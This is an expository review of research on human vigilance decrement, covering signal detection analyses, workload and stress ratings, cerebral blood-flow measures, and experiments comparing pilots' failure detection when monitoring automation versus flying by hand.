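By the 1990s there were enough experiments to examine these patterns statistically. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and her colleagues covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. All the studies involved adults and reported a measure of sensitivity. See's team distinguished sensory tasks, where a signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, where it depends on the meaning of a symbol such as a digit.

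For each condition, they calculated

effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last period) ÷ √MSE

where MSE is the mean square error for the effect of time. A positive number means that sensitivity fell. As Klein and Feltmate report, the average was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. See and her colleagues concluded that loss of sensitivity was much more common than earlier reviewers had believed, and was not confined to fast successive tasks.

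The effect of event rate depended on the kind of task. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. It rose to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, it shrank somewhat as events came faster. Parasuraman's rule therefore holds for sensory tasks but not for cognitive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory load and speed always drain the same resource.

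An effect of 0.73 is also easy to misread, because the error term in the formula reflects how inconsistently people change over a session, not how much they differ from one another. The error term is often smaller than the spread between people. For example, if average d′ falls by 0.3, the error term is 0.4, and people's d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives an effect size of 0.75, but the average drop is only about 0.38 of that standard deviation.

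A more serious problem is that if the original studies misclassified growing caution as lost sensitivity, a meta-analysis that pools their results contains the same error.

### Added memory load and rest

If watching uses limited resources, a second task that needs the same resources should make the decline worse. Helton and Russell tested this in 2011 and 2013 by giving people something to remember while they watched for signals. Detection declined faster when people had to remember either verbal or spatial material. Remembering spatial material did additional harm when the watching task was also spatial, even when people did not have to do the two tasks at the same time.

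This is good evidence against a simple boredom theory, which predicts that giving people more to do should help. It fits resource theory, and it also fits the resource-control account, because a memory task can take attention away from watching without depleting anything. But the type of added task matters. In Mishler and Chen's driving experiment, occasional general-knowledge questions seemed to keep people more engaged. Unlike a continuous memory load, such questions leave long gaps in which a person can give full attention to the road.

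Helton and Russell's 2015 study of rest included a smaller experiment alongside the one with five conditions. In the smaller experiment, 266 students watched for ovals for less than two minutes. They then spent about 105 seconds resting, watching for a target letter or continuing with the ovals, before doing the oval task again. Sensitivity (A′) rose by 0.016 after rest, but fell by 0.024 after the letter task and by 0.025 among those who continued with the ovals. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 among those who continued.

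Rest was again best, but switching to letters did not protect sensitivity, although it prevented the decline in the larger experiment. The benefit of rest therefore seems more secure than the exact ranking of the other activities, and that ranking was the most direct support for resource theory.

A′ can also fall when people merely become more cautious. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by Jason McCarley and his colleagues that show this. For example, if an observer's true d′ stays at 2 while the criterion c rises from 0.5 to 1, A′ drops from about 0.89 to 0.86. That is three quarters of the drop that Helton and Russell found in the larger experiment among students who carried on without a break. The response times do not show whether sensitivity fell, because greater caution should slow people down too. Mishler and Chen's finding of lost sensitivity in their simulated drive has the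 same problem, because it also relied on A′.

Shalev asks whether the decline over a few minutes in such experiments is the same phenomenon as a decline over an hour. Watching 50 ovals a minute may strain people in a way that Mackworth's clock did not.

### Lost sensitivity, growing caution or lapses

Researchers have disagreed about the nature of the decline since they first applied signal detection theory to it in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised the possibility that observers sometimes stop attending to the display altogether.

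By 1977, the evidence seemed to favor observers' growing caution about reporting signals as the explanation. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded from his review that this caution almost always explained part of the decline in detections and often explained all of it. When sensitivity fell, it fell by about 20%. A later analysis by See and colleagues instead favored declining sensitivity as the explanation. Much of the argument since has been about whether the experiments could measure sensitivity at all.

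#### Why rare false alarms are a problem

To calculate d′, researchers need a reasonably accurate false-alarm rate, but observers in vigilance tasks often make almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer inspects 200 non-signals in each half of a session. One false alarm in a half gives a rate of 0.5% and a z of −2.58, while two give a rate of 1% and a z of −2.33. A single accidental key press therefore changes d′ by 0.25.

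With no false alarms, the formula cannot produce an answer, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers have to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.25%. Now suppose that the observer makes no false alarms in either half, while hits fall from 93.3% to 84.1% because she has become more cautious:

First half: d′ = 1.50 + 2.81 = 4.31

Second half: d′ = 1.00 + 2.81 = 3.81

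The observer appears to have lost half a unit of sensitivity only because her false-alarm rate could not fall below zero. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) therefore call for tasks that produce more false alarms.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek demonstrated the problem in 2016. They showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs as lures, and made these as common as the targets. Sensitivity declined over time when they calculated it from all the words, but not when they compared only the targets with the lures, which drew more false alarms than the other non-targets. In that comparison, people had become more cautious.

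The experiment does not show that every decline in sensitivity is false. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's group left out large parts of the earlier literature. Parasuraman's first experiment is harder to dismiss because he collected confidence ratings for every sound.

A large 2021 study by Fernando Luna and colleagues also supports Thomson's argument. Participants watched for small displacements of an arrow, and measured sensitivity fell significantly over the session only among those whose false-alarm rate was close to zero at the start.

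Jerison argued in the 1970s that observers' reluctance to raise false alarms might be part of what makes a task a vigilance task, so researchers who design tasks to produce more false alarms could end up studying something other than vigilance.

#### Separating the causes with psychometric curves

Hits and false alarms provide only two numbers, which is too few to separate sensitivity, caution, lapses of attention and guessing. McCarley and Yusuke Yamani dealt with this by varying the strength of the signal. They then plotted how often people said yes at each strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. The model in a later paper, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, shows how this works:

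P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((x − κ) ÷ τ) + φ × π

Here x is the strength of the evidence, κ is the cutoff above which an attentive observer says yes, and τ is the noise in the observer's judgment. The function Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. The observer lapses on a proportion φ of trials and guesses yes with probability π during a lapse.

Each cause changes the curve differently. A more cautious observer has a higher κ, which moves the curve to the right. A less sensitive observer has a higher τ, which makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't paying attention can miss even an unmistakable signal.

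McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults. Between the first and last parts of the task, people became more cautious, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity. Later work has mostly supported the increases in caution and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in a preregistered replication titled *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses. Another group applied the method to Luna's data and found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

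Memory may explain the difference. McCarley and Yamani's observers had to remember a standard, and their memory of it may have become less exact even though they could see as well as before. That would be consistent with Parasuraman's findings on successive tasks.

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a more recent study of 356 people, makes this explanation less convincing. Participants had to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. The researchers showed them 40 pairs a minute against a moving, noisy background to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People became more cautious, lapsed more and guessed yes less often, but the study found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a flaw in the statistical model.

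This seriously challenges resource theory, which has relied heavily on sensitivity losses. Supporters could attribute the lapses to depletion, but they would give up the prediction that made the theory easiest to test. Mind-wandering explains lapses more directly. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) found evidence linking mind-wandering and lapses, although an association cannot show which came first.

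Gyles and her colleagues found that these changes can barely affect the detection rate. They asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal activity, for which the numbers averaged 490, or malicious activity, for which they averaged 510. The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session for 180 people.

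| Measure | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in judging the average (τ) | 8.71 | 7.96 |
| Lapse rate (φ) | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of guessing yes in a lapse (π) | 70% | 56% |

The cutoff hardly moved, and the detection rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. People got better at judging the numbers, probably through practice, which partly made up for their extra lapses. Practice would not help in the same way with signals that are already obvious. Under the model, the averages in the table imply that people would miss about 1.5% of unmistakable signals at the start and 3.1% at the end.

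This may be the more relevant result for someone watching an automated system. Anyone who is looking can easily recognize a stopped car in the lane ahead, so a driver who misses it has more likely had a lapse of attention than a loss of sensitivity.

### From the laboratory to real work

Vigilance experiments are best at establishing causes. Helton and Russell randomly assigned students to rest or continue the task, so the rest, rather than a pre-existing difference between the groups, explains why the rested group did better afterward.

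Researchers get this kind of control by making the task less like the work it is supposed to represent. In the network-monitoring experiment, one in five displays was a signal. That rate is higher than in many traditional vigilance experiments, and an automated system that failed that often would be useless. Results from such tasks may not carry over to a person who waits hours or weeks for a failure, especially because people adjust their caution to how common signals are.

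Most participants are also new to the task. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect certain signals automatically. After that, performance stayed stable throughout the watch. Experienced operators may therefore sustain their performance better than students, at least with familiar signals. Such practice is less likely to help operators detect a kind of automation failure they have never seen.

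Missing a target in the laboratory usually has trivial consequences, but there is some evidence that detection also declines when the task is more meaningful. In a study described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, trained US soldiers stood in a simulated foxhole for three hours and fired a rifle simulator when silhouettes of enemy troops appeared. The task resembled their job, although they were in no danger. They took longer to detect the targets as time went on, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

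These experiments also didn't compare watching with active work, the comparison that matters most for automation. No comparison group moved the clock pointer by hand, and no group of soldiers was busy with another part of their job.

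## Ratings of effort, stress and brain measures in vigilance tasks

Because people can keep up their detection rate by working harder, researchers have also asked them how the work felt and measured blood flow in their brains.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, disputed the view, held by many psychologists for decades, that vigilance tasks are dull but easy and that too little stimulation causes the decrement. The review drew on four kinds of evidence: the types of task in which detection declines, workload ratings, brain measures, and signs of stress. The first includes Parasuraman's results on fast tasks that rely on memory. The other three use different measurements, so they could support the review's conclusion even if, as later work suggests, sensitivity seldom falls.

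### How demanding the work feels

Vigilance tasks tend to score high on the NASA-TLX. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they generally score higher than memory search, mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning.

Bunce and Sisa give a full set of scores in *Age differences in perceived workload across a short vigil*. They asked 50 employees of a British charity to watch blurred digits for nine minutes and press the space bar whenever they saw a zero. A digit appeared every second, and one in four was a zero. Participants had already sorted a pack of playing cards into suits and practiced the vigilance task for a minute. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each activity.

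| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Ages 16–35 | Ages 45–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| Mental demand | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| Temporal demand | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| Own performance (100 = good) | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| Frustration | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Physical demand | 36.6 | 53.0 |
| **Overall, after the nine-minute task** | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| **Overall, after one minute of practice** | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| **Overall, after card sorting** | 38.8 | 37.1 |

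The overall score is a weighted average:

overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) ÷ 15

Here r is the rating on each scale, and w is the number of times the person chose that scale as the more important in 15 paired comparisons. A simple average of the six ratings would be about 55 in both groups. Weighting raises it to about 64 because people gave more weight to the scales they had rated highly.

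Card sorting takes only a few minutes, so the difference in length could explain some of the gap between the two tasks. But people already rated the vigilance task as more demanding after one minute of practice.

Earlier studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that the high scores came mainly from mental demand and frustration. In Bunce and Sisa's study, effort and mental demand were highest, while frustration was fairly low. Their nine-minute task may have been too short for people to become very frustrated.

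People rate the workload of a vigilance task higher when signals are fainter or events come faster. William Dember and his colleagues had separate groups watch for between one and ten minutes, and those who watched for longer gave higher ratings. A second questionnaire, which asks about the particular mental resources a task uses, also shows a high workload. *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX* reports that scores on both questionnaires were higher when people had to compare events with a remembered standard. The second questionnaire was better than the NASA-TLX at detecting the extra load of doing several tasks at once. A driver who steers also has to watch the road, so the NASA-TLX could understate the workload of manual driving if it responds only weakly to an added task.

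Individual scales are harder to trust. Bunce and Sisa's participants had to press the space bar only about 135 times in nine minutes, yet the older group rated physical demand at 53 out of 100. General discomfort may have influenced all their answers. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, review broader disputes about how to define and measure mental workload.

The ratings also do not follow performance closely. Detection declined by similar amounts in the two age groups, but the older workers' overall workload ratings rose by 18 points between practice and the end of the task, compared with 8 for the younger workers. Bunce and Sisa suggest that the older workers kept up by using more of their attentional resources. However, both groups' ratings ended at about 64, and the older workers' rise was larger mainly because they had rated the practice as easier.

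### The Dundee questionnaire and signs of stress

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, developed by Gerald Matthews and his colleagues, asks how a person feels at the moment. People usually fill it in before and after a task. Its ten scales form three broader measures:

- **Task engagement** combines energy, motivation and concentration.
- **Distress** combines tension, unpleasant mood and a feeling of having little control.
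- **Worry** covers self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts about the task or other matters.

Researchers express the scores relative to a large British sample, so a distress score of 1 means that someone is one standard deviation more distressed than average.

After a vigilance task, people typically report less engagement and more distress. A theory based on low arousal easily explains the loss of engagement, since a drowsy person has little energy or concentration. It explains the distress less well, because a drowsy person should feel less tense.

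*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes similar changes in older studies. After an hour at a simulated radar screen, people felt less attentive and more bored, strained, irritated and tired. In another experiment, fatigue ratings rose 120% in 40 minutes. Muscle tension in the forehead increased during a one-hour watch, and people prone to tension headaches developed them.

Ratings of demand and stress do not always change with detection performance. In one study, people given brief whiffs of scented air detected more signals than people given plain air, but rated the task just as demanding and stressful. Ratings and performance may be more closely related in harder work. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) found that among people supervising several drones at once, high distress went with poorer performance in the more demanding conditions.

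Workload and stress ratings are not fully separate evidence. On the frustration scale of the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, people rate how stressed and annoyed they felt, so anything that makes a task unpleasant can raise both workload and stress ratings.

### Testing whether observers stop trying

Robertson and Manly's mindlessness theory holds that monotony leads observers to withdraw effort. If so, a task designed to produce mindlessness should feel easier than an ordinary vigilance task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this prediction in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*.

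Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Twenty times a minute, a part flashed up as a large dot between two smaller ones. In a good part, the small dots were equally far from the center. One part in twenty was damaged, with one small dot farther out than the other. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The others did a version modeled on Robertson's task, pressing for every good part and holding back for damaged ones. Within each group, 16 students filled in the NASA-TLX and 16 the Dundee questionnaire. Another 64 students sorted cards for four minutes, as a check that the questionnaires were sensitive to differences between tasks.

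Detection declined in both versions, and more steeply in the standard one. Workload ratings for the two versions were almost identical and near the upper end of the scale, while those for card sorting were near the lower end. Students in both versions finished with more distress and less engagement than either the card sorters or the British sample. They also reported more thoughts about the task and how well they were doing, with the average score rising from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm to 0.56 above it.

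Grier and colleagues concluded that observers make a real effort and that mindlessness describes vigilance poorly. The results are evidence against the idea that people do the whole task without thinking. The results also fit an earlier finding, cited by Grier and colleagues, that absentminded people did as well as others on a standard vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding.

The evidence against briefer failures of attention is weaker. A student could work hard for most of the 50 minutes, lose focus for a few seconds at a time, and still remember the session as demanding. Thoughts about one's own performance can also draw attention from the dots, which is why they count as interference on the Dundee questionnaire. With 16 students per group, the workload comparison could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

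Another difficulty is that the two versions score lapses differently. In the standard version, a student who briefly stops responding misses any damaged part that appears. In the modified version, the same lapse counts as a correct detection if the part is damaged and as a false alarm if it is good. This could help explain why the modified version had a higher false-alarm rate (15.8%, against 3.0% in the standard version) and a smaller fall in detection rate. Grier and colleagues instead suggest that the habit of pressing and the need to hold back interfered with each other. False alarms did not increase significantly over the session, so there is no sign that these lapses became more common.

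In a later experiment, *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (2008), 176 people watched for signals that were either easy or hard to see. Visibility affected both their overall performance and how fast it declined. Resource theory predicts this, but it is not obvious that a theory in which people stop paying attention would.

### Blood flow during a watch

If watching takes effort, the brain might show it in ways that do not depend on what people say. Transcranial Doppler sonography measures the speed of blood in the brain's main arteries. A small device in a headband sends ultrasound through the thin bone at the side of the head. Moving red blood cells reflect it at a slightly different frequency, and the difference gives the speed of the blood:

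v = (c × Δf) ÷ (2 × f × cos θ)

Here c is the speed of sound in the body, f is the frequency the device sends out, Δf is the change in frequency, and θ is the angle between the beam and the artery. With a 2-megahertz beam pointing straight along the artery, blood moving at 60 centimeters per second changes the frequency by about 1,560 hertz, which is less than 0.1 percent. Researchers compare each person's reading with their own resting level, so they don't need to know the exact angle as long as the headband stays in place.

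Vigilance studies measure blood flow in the middle cerebral arteries because each carries about 80% of the blood that reaches its half of the brain. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) explain in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* that brain tissue active during mental work produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the small vessels nearby and draws in more blood. The main artery keeps roughly the same width, so the blood in it moves faster.

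That assumption about width matters because the effects are small. If the artery's diameter shrank by 5%, its cross-section would shrink by about 10%, and blood would have to move 11% faster to deliver the same amount. The method also cannot show which part of a hemisphere is active.

Warm and colleagues first describe a 1998 experiment by Mayleben and others, in which people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some looked for a difference between the two lines, and others had to remember the usual length and notice when both lines were longer. In both tasks, detection and the speed of blood flow in the brain declined together. Blood flowed faster overall in the memory task, especially on the right side of the brain.

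Another group looked at the same lines for 30 minutes with nothing to report, and the speed of their blood flow stayed level. A later 40-minute experiment found the same contrast with flashing bars and with bursts of noise. Sitting in front of a dull display is therefore not enough to cause the decline. General changes in heart rate or blood pressure are also unlikely to explain the difference between the two sides of the brain, since they should affect both.

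Comparison with the no-task group does not show whether a resource ran out. People in that group made no special effort at the start, so they had none to withdraw later. In people doing the task, blood flow could slow either because their resources were running down or because they tried hard at first and then gave up.

The measure is ambiguous in another way, because Warm and colleagues take blood speed to reflect both how much of a resource people have and how much they are using. In their account, fast blood flow during a memory task shows that people are working harder, while slowing flow late in a watch shows that they have less left. Both interpretations are plausible, but a theory that allows both can explain almost any change in speed unless researchers say beforehand which one applies.

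### Warning people before a signal

Hitchcock and colleagues made a more specific prediction in a 2003 experiment that Warm and colleagues describe. They reasoned that people who knew when a signal was coming could rest the remainder of the time and save their resources, so detection and the speed of blood flow in the brain should both decline less.

Participants watched a simulated air traffic control display for 40 minutes and looked for planes on a collision course. The display changed 30 times a minute and showed the planes for 0.3 seconds each time. The planes were black on a light background for some people and a barely visible gray for others. Three groups heard a recorded voice say "look" as a warning that a collision course would appear within the next five changes, or about ten seconds. The warnings were 100%, 80% or 40% reliable, and the researchers told each group which to expect.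 A fourth group got no warnings but heard the word "logged" after each response, so that everyone heard a voice.

All the groups detected signals about equally well at first. Detection then stayed steady in the group with perfectly reliable warnings and declined in the others. By the end, detection was best with 100% reliable warnings, followed by 80%, 40% and no warnings. For faint planes, the speed of blood flow on the right side of the brain diverged in the same order.

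This is some of the best evidence for resource theory, but the match appeared only on the right side of the brain when the planes were faint. On the left side, and on both sides when the planes were easy to see, blood flow slowed whether or not people had warnings. Hitchcock (2000), in *Effects of Signal Salience and Cueing on Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity*, reports that fully reliable warnings kept detection steady for both faint and clear planes, so with clear planes detection held up even though blood flow slowed. Warm and colleagues suggest that such physiological differences become measurable only when a task is hard enough.

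In the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003), Warm cautioned that researchers did not yet know what mechanism connected blood flow and performance. He also warned that unreliable cues might take up attention without bringing any real benefit. This is a serious limitation for automated systems, because a driver can rest between alarms only if the alarm catches nearly every failure. With an alarm that reliable, he would have little need to keep watching.

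### Oxygen levels and shorter tasks

A second measure is near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a sensor on the forehead shines light into the head. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood without it, so researchers can estimate how much of the blood in the frontal lobes is carrying oxygen.

In *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007) used both techniques with a 12-minute task. People watched letters flash almost once a second against a pattern of circles and pressed a key for every O. Control groups stared at the same display without a task.

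In the near-infrared experiment with 38 participants, oxygen levels rose 4.0% above the resting level in the group doing the task and 2.0% in the control group. In the task group, the rise was greater on the right side of the brain than on the left. These results support the claim that watching for signals takes more work than just looking at a screen.

The results of the Doppler experiment, with 24 participants, were less clear. Among those doing the task, blood speed was 2% above the resting level on the right and 4% below it on the left, an average fall of 1%. In the control group, it was 1% below the resting level on both sides. The task therefore changed the balance between the two sides without raising the average.

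Detection declined significantly over the 12 minutes, from 96.4% to 88.4% in the Doppler experiment and from 99.6% to 91.6% in the near-infrared one, but neither blood flow nor oxygen did. Warm and colleagues suggest that declines in blood flow and oxygen take longer to appear. If so, falling blood flow cannot explain why detection starts to decline in the first few minutes.

These measures may still help predict who will do well. In an experiment that Warm and colleagues cite, blood-flow responses to a short set of mental tests, together with engagement scores, correlated at 0.36 with later vigilance performance. This accounts for only about 13% of the variation in performance between people, but Warm and colleagues consider it enough to be useful in choosing observers.

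### Boredom and being made to stay

High workload ratings could come from the struggle against boredom. On this view, which researchers call the indirect-cost view, finding the signals is easy, and people work hard mainly to stay in their seats and keep their eyes on the screen. On the direct-cost view, the high ratings come from the work of inspecting events.

*Vigilance, Workload, and Boredom* describes two studies that compared these views. In 1999, Hitchcock and his colleagues reduced the information people had to process, which lowered their workload ratings but left them just as bored. In the second study, listening to relaxing music during the task made people less bored but did not change their workload ratings or reduce their distress or loss of engagement.

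Workload and boredom can therefore change separately, which favors the direct-cost view. The music result is the less convincing of the two, because music gives people something extra to process. It could have made the task less tedious but slightly harder, leaving the workload rating unchanged.

Besides being bored, participants may resent having to be there. The students in Grier and colleagues' study took part to meet a course requirement. They sat alone in a soundproof chamber about two meters square, without their watches or phones, and knew only that the session would last no more than 90 minutes. Some of the distress they reported may have come from these conditions. Surroundings can affect ratings. Warm and colleagues describe an experiment in which jet-engine noise made a vigilance task seem more demanding.

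Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, takes this objection further. He calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, because people do not naturally stare at a display for hours waiting for something rare, but do so because someone else requires it. He therefore thinks describing the decline as growing "invigilance" under enforced monitoring is more useful than describing it as a loss of capacity. He favors designing work so that nobody has to monitor in this way.

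His argument mostly changes the explanation for the students' distress, which was real whether it came from the dots or from having to stay. A driver using partial automation is in a similar position, because the manufacturer designed the system to need a driver who keeps watching. If monitoring is unpleasant because people are forced to do it, that unpleasantness is partly a result of the design. But his argument also makes it harder to use distress as evidence that attentional resources have run out.

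### Watching compared with other work

Like the detection experiments, most of these studies have no manual-control condition, so they show that watching is demanding but not that it is more demanding than doing the same job by hand.

Comparisons with card sorting or mental arithmetic do not fill this gap. People found card sorting, which is active work, much easier than watching for signals, but it is also easier than many jobs that automation takes over. Steering a car might score well above 64 on the NASA-TLX in heavy traffic and well below it on an empty road.

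A 1971 experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* came closer. Marianne Frankenhaeuser and her colleagues measured stress hormones during two three-hour tasks. In one, people responded to lights and sounds by pressing buttons, pulling levers and pushing pedals. In the other, they watched for a light to become brighter. As the researchers expected, the active task raised levels of epinephrine and norepinephrine, but the watching task raised them too. Because the tasks also had different signals and goals, the experiment could not isolate the effect of handing control to a machine.

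## Monitoring against manual control in flight, tracking and air traffic experiments

To isolate the effect of handing over control, researchers must compare people who watch the same display for the same failures and differ only in whether they are steering. Two early attempts, both concerned with pilots, gave opposite results. In 1969 Laurence Young reported that people took two to five times as long to notice a sudden change in how a system responded when they watched someone else control it as when they controlled it themselves. In 1975 Arye Ephrath found that people in a simulated landing noticed failures sooner and missed fewer when an autopilot was flying the part that failed.

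### Feeling a change through the hand

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to explain the conflict with an experiment that they published in a journal in 1979. Five student pilots used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. At unpredictable moments, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick, using the formula

cursor response = (1 − a)/s + a/s²

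Engineers write 1/s for a system in which the stick's position sets the cursor's speed, and 1/s² when it sets the acceleration. The weight on acceleration, a, was normally 0.3, so the stick mostly set the speed. In a failure, a jumped to 0.9, and the cursor tended to keep moving after the operator centered the stick.

The students steered on half the trials and watched a simulated autopilot on the rest. The researchers had adjusted the autopilot so that its errors were about as large as each student's own. In both roles, the students squeezed a trigger when they noticed a change. If they did not respond, the system returned to normal after six seconds.

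All five students responded faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate in that role, on a scale that combines hits and false alarms. The average hit rates differ by more than that description suggests:

| | Steering | Watching the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 48% | 69% |
| False alarms, per six-second interval | 12% | 14% |
| Changes detected during a demanding second task | 35% | 52% |

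The first two rows give a d′ of about 1.2 for steering and 1.6 for watching. The students responded faster when they steered, but they missed about half the changes, and the average response time doesn't include those misses.

Wickens and Kessel attribute the fast detection to proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. When the cursor became harder to control, the students moved the stick faster to compensate, and they could feel themselves doing so. In recordings, hand movements sped up before the typical detection time, and faster movements were associated with somewhat earlier responses.

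The same corrections may explain the misses. Detections rose steeply in the first second or two after a change and more slowly after that. By then, students who were steering had partly adapted to the new behavior, which left less error on the screen to notice. The autopilot did not adapt, so its errors stayed visible and students who were watching kept detecting them.

Because the same five people played both roles, they could also use what they learned by steering when it was their turn to watch. To prevent this, Kessel and Wickens (1982) divided 18 people into separate groups in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. This time the people who steered were both faster and more accurate than the monitors. In *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, Kessel and Wickens report that the advantage of steering was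 about five times as large as before on a score that combined speed and accuracy. The monitors did about as well as those in the first experiment, so the larger advantage came from better performance by the people who steered. Kessel and Wickens suggest that switching between roles led the original five to rely too much on what they saw and too little on what they felt.

Each group spent three days either steering or monitoring, then three more in the same role or the other one. People who had steered first became better monitors than people who had monitored from the start. Monitoring first helped people little with steering, and that benefit was gone by the second day. With about six people in a group, the size of these effects is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, experiments whose monitors learned the task by hand will make monitoring look easier than it would be for someone who has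 only watched.

The role of the hand is less clear than these results imply. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a further experiment in which Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance. They expected detection to get worse, but it did not. The result shows that the resistance was not essential, but it does not rule out proprioception, because people can feel where their hand is even when a stick moves freely.

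Steering may instead help simply by keeping people involved. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) separated involvement from feedback by giving some people a stick that did nothing. These people saw a replay of someone else's errors and believed they were in control. Van den Eijkel (2023) reports in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* that people with real control noticed a change in about one second, those with the dummy stick took about 50% longer, and passive monitors took three to five times as long as those with real control.

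That suggests involvement accounts for most of the benefit. But in a second experiment, the same people had real control until two seconds before the change, when the screen switched to a recording, and they were about as slow as when they only watched. The abrupt switch may have confused them, so neither experiment shows how much of the benefit comes from involvement and how much from feedback.

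### Why landing an aircraft gave the opposite result

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that pilots can be better at detecting failures when they monitor than when they fly by hand. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the ground, in three levels of wind. The autopilot flew both axes (left–right and up–down), only one of them, or neither. Pilots noticed a failure faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis, and they missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand.

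Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload on detection from that of the pilot's role, and found that the role mattered more. Workload was highest when pilots had an active part in control, and strong winds lengthened detection times, so pilots who fly by hand may miss things partly because they are busy.

The type of failure probably explains much of the difference. Van den Eijkel writes that in the landing experiments the aircraft drifted slowly off its path, by about 1.25 degrees to the side after 100 seconds. When pilots were flying by hand, the fault was in the flight director, a display that shows them where to point the aircraft. A pilot who followed the display would fly off course without feeling anything unusual in the controls. Wickens and Kessel similarly note that a slow drift provides little information through the hand, because it does not require the pilot to handle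 the aircraft in a new way.

In 1981, William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the two sets of results, and Gawron finds it plausible. Controlling a system helps a person detect failures if doing so provides useful cues and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, it just takes attention away from looking for failures.

Gawron also describes a 1980 experiment in which Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic made detection worse for people who were monitoring, while a second tracking task made detection worse for people who were steering. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation may shift the operator's workload from controlling movements to perceiving and thinking, without necessarily reducing it. If so, people who are monitoring may be especially vulnerable to distractions that occupy the mind but not the hands.

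### When the autopilot hides the problem

An autopilot can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Van den Eijkel describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

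In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 airline and commercial pilots detected hidden problems of this kind in a moving simulator. Each pilot experienced a gradual engine failure and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism, and asked them to speak aloud as if to a co-pilot.

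| Problem | Control | Mean detection time | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | 20.5 s | 9–39 s |
| Engine failure | Manual | 20.8 s | 21 s | 8–42 s |
| Ice | Autopilot | 77.7 s | 79.5 s | 52–95 s |
| Ice | Manual | 69.8 s | 74 s | 37–92 s |

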